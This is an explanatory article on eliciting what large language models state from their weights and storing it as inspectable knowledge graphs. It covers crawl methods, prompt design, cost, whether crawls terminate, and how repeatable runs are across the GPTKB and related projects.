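# Extracting what language models know into knowledge graphs that scientists can inspect and correct

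## What it means to take a model's knowledge out and write it down

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and the model picks up facts in the process. If you ask a model what aspirin does in the body, it will usually answer, without a database or search engine, that aspirin blocks an enzyme called cyclooxygenase-1. The facts a model can state from its weights alone are called its parametric knowledge, even though some of them are false.

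Because nobody can read the aspirin fact directly from a model's weights, researchers question the model systematically and store its answers as a large collection of short statements, which people can search, check and correct. This method is called knowledge materialisation.

### Triples and graphs

Each statement, called a triple, consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The aspirin fact becomes (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1). Triples link up because the object of one is often the subject of another. Cyclooxygenase-1 helps to produce thromboxane, and thromboxane makes blood platelets clump, so a reader can follow three links from aspirin to blood clotting. A knowledge graph is a collection of triples in which the subjects and objects are nodes and the relations are the links between them. Many papers call a knowledge graph a knowledge base.

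Triples suit science poorly in some respects. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of efforts to automate research, King (2026) points out that scientific claims commonly involve negation, uncertainty, timing and experimental context, and that a bare triple has little room for them. The aspirin triple, for example, gives no dose and omits that aspirin permanently disables each enzyme molecule, which is why a small daily dose works against clots.

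A graph is still useful to scientists because they can read information straight off it, query it reliably and compare it with other graphs, which are the reasons *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) gives for choosing one. Answers in a chat window offer none of these advantages. Researchers have mostly questioned a model to study one thing, such as its accuracy or bias, computed a score and thrown the answers away, so the next study has to start again. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls this habit "prompt-and-discard". If the answers are stored as triples instead, a pharmacologist can dispute one, note which model produced it and when, and replace it with a better one, and a colleague can later see what changed. A large graph also lets people browse a model's knowledge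 casually and analyse it statistically, which they otherwise can't do. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for building a graph of 100 million triples.

### From fill-in-the-blank tests to open questions

The idea that a language model might serve as a kind of database goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) from existing collections and turned each into a sentence with a gap, like "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the gap, and it counted as knowing the fact if it predicted the missing word correctly. Much of the test came from Wikidata, the public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. This part covered 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each.

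BERT-large, a Google model from the year before, did surprisingly well without any extra training. On general questions it placed the right word among its top ten 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a knowledge base that a purpose-built system extracted from text. It did badly on relations where one subject has many correct objects. Petroni and colleagues wrote the fill-in-the-blank sentences by hand and found that rewording them sometimes got a better answer from the same model, so their test gave only a lower bound on the model's knowledge. The makers of later, much larger graphs repeat this caveat.

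This set-up took triples as input and returned a score, whereas Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, produced graphs. They had several models fill the gaps, parsed the completed sentences into triples, and measured the distance between the resulting graphs by counting the nodes and links to insert, delete or swap to turn one into another. On sentences about birthplaces, a copy of the model RoBERTa that they trained from scratch started out 141 edits away from the finished RoBERTa. After seven passes through the training text, the distance had fallen to 121.5, while BERT was 16.5 edits away. Graphs could therefore show how a model changes as it learns, though only on the subjects covered by the gap sentences.

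That restriction is the main objection to fixed tests of any kind. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name availability bias to people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Hu and colleagues apply the term to AI testing because a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with known answers, can reveal only knowledge that its designers thought to ask about. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which presents an encyclopedia that a model wrote from memory, makes the same point about a single multiple-choice question, from which the experimenter learns one fact about one subject they chose themselves.

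Testing a model with a set of questions can underestimate or overestimate what it knows. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) observe in *Beyond Questions* that a model may know a great deal that no question covers, and that a high score on the existing questions doesn't prove broad knowledge. They propose asking the model for everything it knows about Martin Luther King, for example, rather than just his birth date.

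There is some evidence that the problem is real and not just a debating point. When Hu and colleagues put open questions of this kind to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and repeated them for each new thing it mentioned, the answers included 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies. Wikidata has no such relations, so a test made out of Wikidata triples would have missed all of them. (How many of those triples are true is another matter.)

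Open questions reduce the experimenter's bias but do not eliminate it. The prompt used to build that graph has the model return an empty list for any subject that is not a named entity. A person or a company plainly qualifies, an enzyme might, and a reaction mechanism probably would not. The remaining bias is at least written in the prompt, where other people can read it.

### The epistemic twin

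In April 2026, Razniewski and colleagues turned this line of work into a general proposal in *Epistemic Twins*. They see two established ways of studying a language model. Benchmarks treat the model as a black box and score it on preset tasks. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look inside the model and try to trace an output to particular weights. Both approaches, they argue, depend on the experimenter's hypotheses: "one must know what to look for to find it". For example, a researcher who traces how a model recalls aspirin's target has already decided that aspirin is worth studying.

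Their third way is to build an epistemic twin, a very large, human-readable graph that approximates everything a given model believes. Analysts build the graph and then look for patterns in it, as they would with any other dataset, without first choosing a hypothesis. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), which describes a tool for building such graphs in a web browser, relays the further suggestion that twins should ship with models as a standard auditing document. Developers already publish model cards, which are short fact sheets about their models, and these are the precedent. Shipping twins with models was still an aspiration as of November 2026, when the tool's makers hoped to turn the twin "from a demonstration of principle into everyday practice".

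A twin trades explanation for breadth. It records that the model states the aspirin fact but not how the weights produce the statement, so anyone who wants to know why a model makes a certain mistake will still need interpretability. A twin is also likely to be incomplete. Giordano and colleagues describe an extracted graph as a lower bound on what the model holds, because the wording of the prompt affects what comes out. This raises the question of how much can be missing before "twin" is the wrong word.

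### What "know" can mean

Does a model know that aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase-1, or does it merely produce the sentence? In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned each of five philosophical definitions of knowledge into a condition that a language model could meet or fail. They also asked 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition.

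| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true, and the model also accepts whatever follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model has high confidence in it, and there is a justification that people can at least partly follow | 47% agree | 57% agree |
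| Knowledge as a basic notion | it is in the model's "knowledge bank"; on the loosest reading, the model outputs it | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | it is true, and the model arrives at it purely by aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive success | it is true, and accepting it probably leads to other true and relevant statements | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

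The same model can know a fact under one definition of knowledge and not under another. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, about platypuses. It correctly answered that they are mammals and have fur, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that a platypus is not a mammal, so under the strict true-belief definition the model does not know that it is one. Under justified true belief it does, because when asked to explain step by step, it gave a sound account of why platypuses count as mammals despite laying eggs. It also knows this under the predictive-success definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all of the time.

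Hu and colleagues place their extracted graph under the loose form of the third definition, which both professions reject. The graph contains false statements and statements that contradict each other, so no definition that requires truth could cover it. They keep the term "knowledge base" because the field uses it, and add that "belief base" would be equally appropriate. Fierro and colleagues advise against the loose definition because it makes knowledge indistinguishable from belief. That is hardly a drawback for someone who wants to inspect a model, since finding false beliefs is a large part of the purpose. Cohen and colleagues had already made a workable distinction, counting whatever the model states as a belief and only its true beliefs as knowledge.

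Even "belief" is slightly too strong a word for what a stored triple records. Fierro and colleagues reserve the word for a statement in which the model has high confidence relative to the alternatives, but a triple may show only that the model produced the statement once, in reply to one prompt.

### People, documents and models as sources

A graph extracted from a model looks the same as one extracted from documents, but its triples come without a source. In document extraction, a program records the claims in a pharmacology paper, for example, as triples, and a reader can trace each triple back to the paper. Most tools that build graphs with the help of language models work this way. Giordano and colleagues distinguish their tool from these because it extracts triples from the model itself.

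The difference between describing the world and describing a model matters most when a triple is wrong. One graph extracted from GPT-6-Luna states that the Transamerica Pyramid, a skyscraper in San Francisco, has two wings near its base, when they are actually near the top. This is a mistake to fix if the graph is meant to describe San Francisco, but an accurate record of a false belief if it is meant to describe GPT-6-Luna. Anyone who corrects such a graph therefore needs to keep the original statement somewhere, or the graph will stop describing the model.

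People wanted machines whose knowledge they could read long before language models existed. Expert systems, the programs that dominated AI in the 1980s, worked from explicit facts and rules. The earliest, DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. Users could inspect the reasoning of expert systems, and King notes that these systems did not hallucinate as long as their facts and rules were correct. The difficulty of getting facts and rules into them, which the field called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, held them back. Specialists often could not put what they knew into words, and when they could, they had to work with engineers for a long time to turn it into formal rules.

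The resources that make explanation and targeted correction possible are expensive to build by hand, and King argues that language models now remove this obstacle. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, describes the same obstacle and also uses a language model to overcome it. King's argument is about models that read the scientific literature and translate it into formal statements, each linked to its evidence. He holds that what a model stores in its own weights cannot be trusted directly, so his argument does not apply to a graph extracted from those weights.

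The low price does transfer. Hu and colleagues estimate that their graph cost about a hundredth of a cent per correct triple, and cite an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for projects built by hand. At that price, statements are no longer scarce. The expensive part is finding out which of them are correct, which again requires specialists.

The work from model to corrected graph runs through six stages, some of which can overlap:

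1. Elicit: prompt the model for what it can state about aspirin, then about each new thing that it mentions.
2. Merge: decide whether "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" denote the same thing, and join them if they do.
3. Confine to a field: keep the pharmacology and leave out the history of the company that first sold the drug.
4. Check: look for a publication whose text supports the triple.
5. Correct: have an expert remove, rewrite or qualify what is wrong.
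6. Feed back: supply the corrected triples to the model along with a question, or change its weights so that it states the fact differently.

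## How a model is questioned until it has listed what it knows

Elicitation usually takes the form of a crawl: the model answers a prompt about aspirin, for example, and then a prompt about each new thing in its answer, much as a search engine finds web pages by following the links on pages it has already visited. Published crawls differ in their prompts and their size, but they share one loop:

1. Put a starting point, the seed entity, into a queue.
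2. Take the entity at the front of the queue and prompt the model for triples about it.
3. Store the triples.
4. Sort their objects into named things, such as a university, and plain values, such as a date or a length.
5. Add every named thing that the crawl has not met before to the back of the queue.
6. Return to step 2, until the queue is empty or the crawl hits a limit on depth, time or money.

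New entities join the back of the queue, so the crawl asks about everything one link away from the seed before it asks about things two links away. This order is called breadth-first search. The crawl does not ask about plain values, such as the number 1890, because there is little to ask about them. An entity that never appears as an object in an answer never enters the queue, so the crawl misses it even if the model could state many facts about it.

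### A separate question for every relation

*Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* introduced the loop in 2023, using an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Step 2 was the laborious part, taking four rounds of prompts to get triples about an entity such as Barack Obama. First, Cohen and colleagues had the model complete the sentence "Barack Obama is also known as" three times, which gave up to three other names for him. Then they showed the model seven worked examples from Wikidata and asked which relations apply to him, such as "spouse" or "place of birth". They asked for three rewordings of each relation, since a model may answer a question about someone's profession better than one about their occupation. Finally, they asked for the objects of every relation in every wording, and kept an object only if at least two wordings had produced it.

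The last round also let the model decline to answer. The researchers looked for questions that it got wrong and added them to the prompt as worked examples with the answer "Don't know". For instance, if the model named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, they could add a question about Clinton's children with the answer "Don't know". Five of the ten examples in the prompt were of this kind.

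Both additions raised the share of correct facts. On 20 seeds that the team used for design decisions, a version with neither rewordings nor "Don't know" examples returned 88 facts per seed within two links, and 56% of them were correct. Adding the "Don't know" examples raised the correct share to 72% but cut the number of facts to 46 per seed. With the rewordings as well, the crawl returned 70 facts per seed, and 86% were correct.

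On 100 new seeds, many of them obscure, the full method yielded an average of 21 facts within two links of each seed. On 20 very famous seeds, such as Aristotle and Canada, it yielded an average of 61. Some of the relations, such as the number of championships the Boston Celtics have won, appeared in neither the prompts nor Wikidata.

This method requires many calls to the model. Each relation needs three calls to generate rewordings, then one call for each of up to four wordings to get the objects. A person with ten relations takes about 70 calls, and alternative names multiply the object calls. At that rate, crawling 5.8 million entities, the number the next team prompted, would need some 400 million calls. Cohen and colleagues stopped after two links, citing both the cost and the spread of errors, because a wrong object becomes the subject of more wrong triples.

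### One prompt per entity

When Hu and colleagues built GPTKB, their graph of what GPT-4o-mini can state, they replaced the four rounds with a single prompt. The prompt names a subject and asks the model for all the facts it can give about that subject, as triples. At least one triple must give the subject's type, as in (Vienna, instanceOf, City). If a relation has several objects, each gets its own triple.

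The prompt also gives a rough number of facts to return. Without this guidance, the number of triples varied too little between subjects, though one would expect far more about Einstein than about most people. Hu and colleagues therefore wrote that the number may be 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and as low as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and left the model to judge which subjects are popular.

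GPT-4o-mini's output stayed close to the two numbers of triples given in the prompt, 10 and 50. In the finished graph, 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others are close to one of these values. The length of an entity's list is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knows about it. The prompts in the 2023 crawl did not specify a number, and the length of a person's list rose with the number of facts that Wikidata holds about them (correlation 0.61).

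The length of the list depends on the model, too. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) lowered the suggested number of triples for popular subjects to between 25 and 50 or more, and tried the new prompt on 100 entities with three OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 typically returned 47 triples per entity, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano 8. In short crawls about ancient Babylon, Giordano and colleagues got an average of 10 triples per entity from Llama-3.3-70B and 106 from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some of these gaps presumably reflect differences in what the models know, but a good part must come from how each model tends to write lists.

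Using a single prompt for each subject gives the model less opportunity to say that it doesn't know something. In the 2023 crawl, the model could answer "Don't know" for each relation separately. In GPTKB, it can return an empty list for a subject it doesn't know, but if it is unsure of one fact, it can only leave that fact out. The suggested minimum of about five facts may discourage such omissions when the model knows only two facts about a subject, such as a village.

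Hu and colleagues also used OpenAI's structured output feature, which forces every answer into a fixed form, here a list of subjects, relations and objects. This makes the answers easy for a program to read. The fixed form also stopped the model from adding qualifications and descriptions, some of which it had made up.

### Telling names from values

Hu and colleagues found that early versions of their crawl kept expanding into translations and facts about words. The objects in a model's answers can be almost anything, including dates, web addresses and half-sentences. If a crawl treats a phrase such as "various fish species" as a new subject, the model can easily produce statements about it, such as its translations into other languages, and each translation becomes another phrase to ask about.

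Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini itself to recognise names, because most existing programs for this had been trained on whole sentences and did badly on short labels without context. In a second prompt, they gave the model a list of phrases and asked which were named entities, such as people, organisations and works of art. Only the named entities went into the queue.

Even a good model can't always tell from a label alone whether it is a plain value or something to ask about. For example, "01099" is both a postcode in Dresden and the name of a band. The 2026 version of the crawl therefore shows the model the whole triple, so it can treat 01099 as a plain value in (Neustadt Dresden, postalCode, 01099) and as a band to ask about in (Frisch, partOfBand, 01099). With this context, GPT-5-mini sorted 96 of 100 test cases correctly. The prompt for triples now also includes a short description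 of its subject, so that a question about Munich returns facts about the city rather than the 2005 film of that name.

### Outward from Vannevar Bush

GPTKB starts from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined a machine that would link documents. The choice was a tribute. Hu and colleagues argue that the starting point hardly matters, because general knowledge is so densely connected that any starting point with links to well-known things would work.

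The graph holds 41 triples about Bush. Their objects include MIT, where he worked, and Everett, Massachusetts, where he was born, and the crawl added both to its queue. Another object is the number of his children, which is wrong by one and was not queued because it is a plain value. The crawl reached Alan Turing two links from Bush and Kyoto three links away. Within three links, it also found the Boston Tea Party, the Manhattan Project and *The Times*.

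This growth has no obvious end, so Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl at a depth of ten links. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), a later study of the method, describes this limit as artificial. By the time they stopped, Hu and colleagues had prompted GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million entities and received triples for 2.9 million of them. For the rest, the model returned an empty list. An empty list doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows nothing about the subject, because the prompt also asks for one when the subject is not a named entity. This catches phrases that were wrongly sorted as named entities.

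The result was 101 million triples, 37 million of them with an entity as the object and 64 million with a plain value. The extraction took 27 hours. The prompts for different entities do not depend on each other, so Hu and colleagues could send OpenAI up to 100 batches of 10,000 entities at once.

The crawl cost $3,500, including trial runs. Dividing that by the roughly 33 million triples that web searches confirmed gives the reported figure of a hundredth of a cent per correct triple. Earlier automatic methods, which mostly harvested web pages, had cost between 1 and 15 cents. Comparisons with these methods, or with work by hand, somewhat favor the crawl because the $3,500 covers only calls to the model, not staff time, and the correct triples are still mixed with 68 million others.

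### Repeating the crawl with stronger models

Hu and colleagues considered using GPT-4o instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but estimated that it would cost about $825,000. They assumed that each call would cost 15 times as much and that GPT-4o, with perhaps 25 times as many weights, would hold 25 times as much knowledge to extract.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues estimate in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web* that more than 60% of the first graph's triples were invented. Some entities had over 100,000 triples, nearly all of them fictitious. In summer 2025 the team therefore repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, then among the strongest models available, and called the result GPTKB v1.5. The new crawl again reached entities up to ten links from Vannevar Bush, and it took over 9 million calls to the model.

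A third large graph, GPTKB 2.0, followed in August 2026. Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to generate its triples and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort and merge the objects.

| Graph | Model that stated the triples | Triples | Entities | Time | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
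| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

The second crawl cost a small fraction of the estimated $825,000. It doesn't test that estimate directly because it used GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. But the assumption that a stronger model yields a far larger graph looks doubtful, since GPT-4.1 produced about as many triples as GPT-4o-mini. It spread them over twice as many entities, averaging 16 triples per entity instead of 35. The size of a graph seems to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on where someone stops the crawl.

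GPTKB 2.0 needed 47.7 million calls. Only about a million of these asked for triples, but they made up 59.5% of the cost because GPT-5.1 is expensive and its answers are long. Sorting took 33.7 million calls and 22.6% of the cost, since each object now goes to the model separately with its triple. Most of the remaining cost came from deciding which names denote the same thing. Based on the team's estimates of how many triples are true, the two later graphs each cost about two hundredths of a cent per correct triple, roughly double the figure for the first graph.

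From v1.5 onwards, a reader can also see how the crawl might have arrived at an entity, because Hu and colleagues store each entity's distance from the seed and its parent, the entity whose triples mention it. The Japanese city of Nara, for example, is in layer 5 with the island of Honshu as a parent, and the Todai-ji temple is in layer 6 with Nara as its parent. This record is only rough, because the crawl ran so many prompts at once that it did not keep strictly to breadth-first order. The team worked out the shortest paths in the finished graph afterwards, so the crawl may have first reached Nara by a different path.

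Few scientists need a graph of several million entities. The browser tool that Giordano and colleagues released in November 2026 lets users run a small crawl. Users choose a model, a topic, a seed and whether to request a small, medium or large number of facts per entity. They can also limit the number of entities, the depth, the running time and the cost. The first triples typically arrive within half a minute. The largest crawl that Giordano and colleagues report started from Berlin, kept to the topic of Germany and produced 223,237 triples in 6.3 days.

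### Articles instead of triples

The loop also works for other kinds of output. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski have a model write encyclopedia articles, in which links to other articles take the place of objects. The model first proposes six or seven section headings that suit the subject. For Vannevar Bush, one of them is "As We May Think and the Memex", after his 1945 essay and the machine it describes. The model then writes the article under these headings, by default in about 700 words, and marks the names in it as links. A second prompt is used to decide which links deserve an article. This step should keep the memex and Tufts University, and drop "engineer" because it is too general and "History of Vannevar Bush" because it leads back to the same subject.

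Starting from Bush, GPT-5-mini wrote just over a million articles containing 70.2 million links. Only 1.5% of the links added a new subject to the queue, mainly because articles keep mentioning the same well-known subjects. The website that accompanies *LLMPEDIA* shows how each article's links were narrowed down. The article on the Association for Computational Linguistics, a learned society, has 129 links. Of these, 14 remained after removing repeats and subjects that the crawl already had, 6 passed the check for names, and 4 went into the queue.

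Saeed and Razniewski counted the subjects at each distance from Bush, which gives an unusually clear view of how a crawl spreads:

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects found | Subjects whose own links the crawl followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 2,344 | 2,344 |
| 3 | 40,923 | 40,923 |
| 4 | 321,319 | 89,836 |
| 5 | 507,940 | 40,938 |
| 6 | 191,364 | 0 |

The fall at the end happens because the crawl was stopped at about a million articles, so it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini was running out of subjects. For 84% of the subjects, the crawl never followed the links in their articles. Most of what a large crawl collects therefore lies at its outer edge, where a connection may be missing only because the crawl ended too soon. Model calls for the whole project, including checks and side experiments, cost about $3,500, helped by a half-price rate for requests that can wait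 up to a day.

Prose can state facts that do not fit neatly into a triple, such as the distance between two cities. A triple links two items by a relation, but a distance involves three items: two cities and a number. In GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 produced a relation specific to one city, as in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). Because Dresden appears only in the relation's name, a search for everything linked to Dresden will miss this fact.

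The facts a model includes in an article depend both on what it knows and on what makes a readable text of a certain length. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a fact's absence from an article is no evidence that the model lacks it. A list of triples can also omit facts the model knows, but it can run to 100 entries without reading badly.

Articles are also much harder to search and correct than triples. A link shows that two subjects are connected but not how, so a program has to work out the relationship from the surrounding sentence. To check facts, Saeed and Razniewski first had another model extract up to ten separate claims from each article, and they did this for only 2,010 subjects. Triples don't need this step, and an expert can change a wrong entry without rewriting any surrounding text. Triples hold less detail, but they are the better choice for a graph that experts are meant to correct.

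## Whether the questioning ends and whether a second run gives the same graph

A crawl ends by itself only when its queue is empty, and none of the large crawls emptied theirs. A crawl that keeps growing may still be finding real things, but a model can also keep inventing names and facts about them for as long as the crawl runs. If a second run with the same settings gives different triples, an expert who corrects the first graph may be correcting statements the model would not produce again, and anyone comparing two models can't tell real differences from random variation between runs.

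Giordano and Razniewski tested both properties in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*. Crawls without a topic limit are too expensive to repeat many times, so they chose three small topics: ancient Babylon, the American TV series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of forty large German companies. The seeds were King Hammurabi, the character Sheldon Cooper and the index itself. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered in English at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each fragment of text, and at 0 the model always picks the fragment it scores highest.

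They ran each crawl ten times. For Babylon, they then changed one setting at a time, using ten seeds, ten languages, ten runs at temperature 1, and two runs on each of six models. The experiments took place in June and July 2025 and cost about $80 in calls to OpenAI.

### Crawls that ended and crawls that did not

All 30 runs with the basic settings emptied their queues, typically within two to three hours. So did every run with a different seed or the higher temperature. Changing the language or the model gave mixed results:

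| Crawl | Runs that ended | Average entities | Average triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Babylon | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, *The Big Bang Theory* | 10 of 10 | 163 | 1,137 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, DAX 40 | 10 of 10 | 274 | 1,656 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Babylon in ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 30,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Babylon | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Babylon | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
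| Llama 4 Scout, Babylon | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, Babylon | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B, Babylon | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 |

Giordano and Razniewski stopped the Italian, German and French crawls, which were still unfinished after 96 hours. Their queues had filled up with slightly different names for things the crawls already had. In Italian, for example, "governo di Elam" (the government of Elam, a neighbouring kingdom) led to "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese". A program that compares names letter by letter treats these as two entities and queries the model about both. English, Russian and Spanish are also common on the web, but the crawls in those languages finished.

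The three models that never finished produced four kinds of runaway output:

- Catalogue numbers, often invented. Llama 4 Scout gave "Q768509" as an entity, in the format that Wikidata uses for its entries.
- Phrases that are not names. DeepSeek-R1 classed "section of Babylon" as a named entity.
- Things outside the topic. Llama 4 Scout listed Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947.
- Loops. Teuken turned the name Nabu-mukin-zeri into "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu" and so on, and each extra syllable counted as a new entity.

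Teuken also kept breaking the required output format, which disrupted its crawls.

A crawl can only end if each prompt eventually adds fewer than one new entity on average. A model keeps this average up if it returns triples for names it doesn't recognise instead of an empty list, so Giordano and Razniewski suspect that endless crawls are related to a model's tendency to hallucinate. Their later work, *Beyond Questions*, gives this some support. It tested three models on 100 things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the iPhone 19 Pro. Llama 4 Scout returned triples for 91 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and GPT-5.4 for 22. Llama 4 Scout's result fits its endless crawls, but the test included none of the models whose Babylon crawls had ended, so the comparison is incomplete.

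Hu and colleagues also found runs of made-up names in the first large graph, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" followed by "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

Newer crawls suggest that no model can simply be trusted to finish, and that whether a crawl ends depends on the combination of model, language and settings. In 2026, Giordano and colleagues repeated the Babylon crawl in German and Italian with Llama 3.3, still comparing names letter by letter. Both runs ended in under 40 minutes, although GPT-4.1-mini had run for four days in the same languages. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in about an hour in 2025, hit a six-hour limit after finding 7,129 entities and answering prompts about only 2,175 of them. The set-up was not identical, since a different model now sorted names from values, and gpt-oss-120b returned about 24 triples per entity instead of 6.

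Users of the browser tool can watch for signs of a runaway crawl while it is running. The queue normally grows and then empties, but in a runaway crawl it keeps growing and the log fills with near-duplicate names. The long crawl about Germany ended by itself after finding 29,423 entities.

Nobody has estimated when the queue would run out in a crawl of general knowledge. When Hu and colleagues finished GPTKB 2.0, they still hadn't asked the model about roughly 600,000 entities in the queue. Such a crawl would never end if the model kept inventing entities on even one topic. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* offers a rule of thumb for deciding when to stop. The Babylon crawls ended about 20 links from the seed, so a crawl that stops at depth *n* should have exhausted any topic it reached by depth *n* − 20. By this rule, the first two GPTKB graphs, which stopped at depth 10, can't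 be assumed to completely cover any topic as broad as Babylon. They may completely cover some narrower topics, since the DAX 40 crawls needed only eight layers.

### How alike two runs are

Giordano and Razniewski compared runs by size, exact wording and meaning. In their example of two tiny runs, the first yields {Hammurabi, Marduk Temple, Nebuchadnezzar} and the second yields {Hammurabi, Temple of Marduk}.

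They measured how much the size varies with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The runs have 3 and 2 entities, so the mean is 2.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the coefficient is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. A lower coefficient means the size varies less between runs.

For exact wording, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of names in both runs divided by the number of different names in either:

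J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Only "Hammurabi" is in both runs, and there are four different names in all, so J = 1/4 = 0.25.

To compare names by meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns each name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. A name counts as matched if its similarity to some name in the other run is at least 0.95, where identical names score 1. In the example, "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" match, so two of the three names in the first run are matched, as are both names in the second. The average is (66.7% + 100%) / 2 = 83.3%.

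Another measure averages the similarity between each name and its closest counterpart, even when that similarity is below 0.95. It is harder to interpret because even graphs about unrelated topics score 0.44, while the other two similarity measures correctly give them zero.

| Topic, ten runs each | Variation in number of entities | Jaccard similarity | Matches in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
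| *The Big Bang Theory* | 0.18 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

Repeated runs produce graphs of similar size, but their contents are much less similar. About a third of the names pooled from two Babylon runs occur in both, while over half of the names in each run match a name in the other by meaning. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed".

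That conclusion looks too generous, because the two figures have different denominators. Two runs of 100 names with 50 in common have a Jaccard similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. So when runs are about equal in size, a score of 0.33 means that each shares half of its names with the other, and allowing for different wording only raises this from about 50% to 58%. In the first two Babylon runs, only 152 of the 1,060 names that occurred only in the first had a close match in meaning in the second. The threshold of 0.95 is strict and must miss some rewordings, but much of the difference between runs seems to be in content rather than wording.

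Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 names from the first run that were missing from the second. Five appeared in the second run in a slightly different form, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", and two appeared as plain values. Three were missing because no answer contained the triple that would have led to them. The remaining ten, including the Valley of the Kings, were missing because the crawl never reached the entities that had led to them in the first run.

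The triples about a single entity can vary just as much. GPT-4.1-mini gave 14 triples about Hammurabi in one run and 40 in another, and two of the runs shared only three triples about him. Its answers about Ereshkigal, the goddess of the underworld, varied far less: the same ten triples appeared in at least seven of the ten runs.

Results for famous entities are more repeatable than those for obscure ones. For Babylonian entities that are not in Wikidata, Jaccard similarity was 0.22 and 49% had a match in meaning. For the quarter with the most Wikidata statements, the figures were 0.51 and 72%. This is a problem for specialised scientific graphs, because much of what they contain is seldom written about.

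Averages over many entities vary less from run to run than individual statements do. In *Beyond Questions*, 20 models each listed facts about the same 500 entities five times, and their overall scores for accuracy and coverage barely changed. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.01. One run may therefore be enough to rank models, even if it is unreliable for deciding whether a model holds a particular belief.

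### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Some of the variation arises before a crawl begins. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the prompt about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 cases it returned about 21 triples, and in 32 it returned about 38. The program couldn't parse ten other answers, and the published figures don't account for the remaining six.

The 52 shorter answers contained 1,116 triples but only 79 different ones, so each triple appeared in about 14 answers on average. The average overlap between answers was 0.67, counting only exact matches. The finished graph has 41 triples about Bush, its seed, so the crawl probably got one of the longer answers. A shorter answer would have given it about half as many facts about him.

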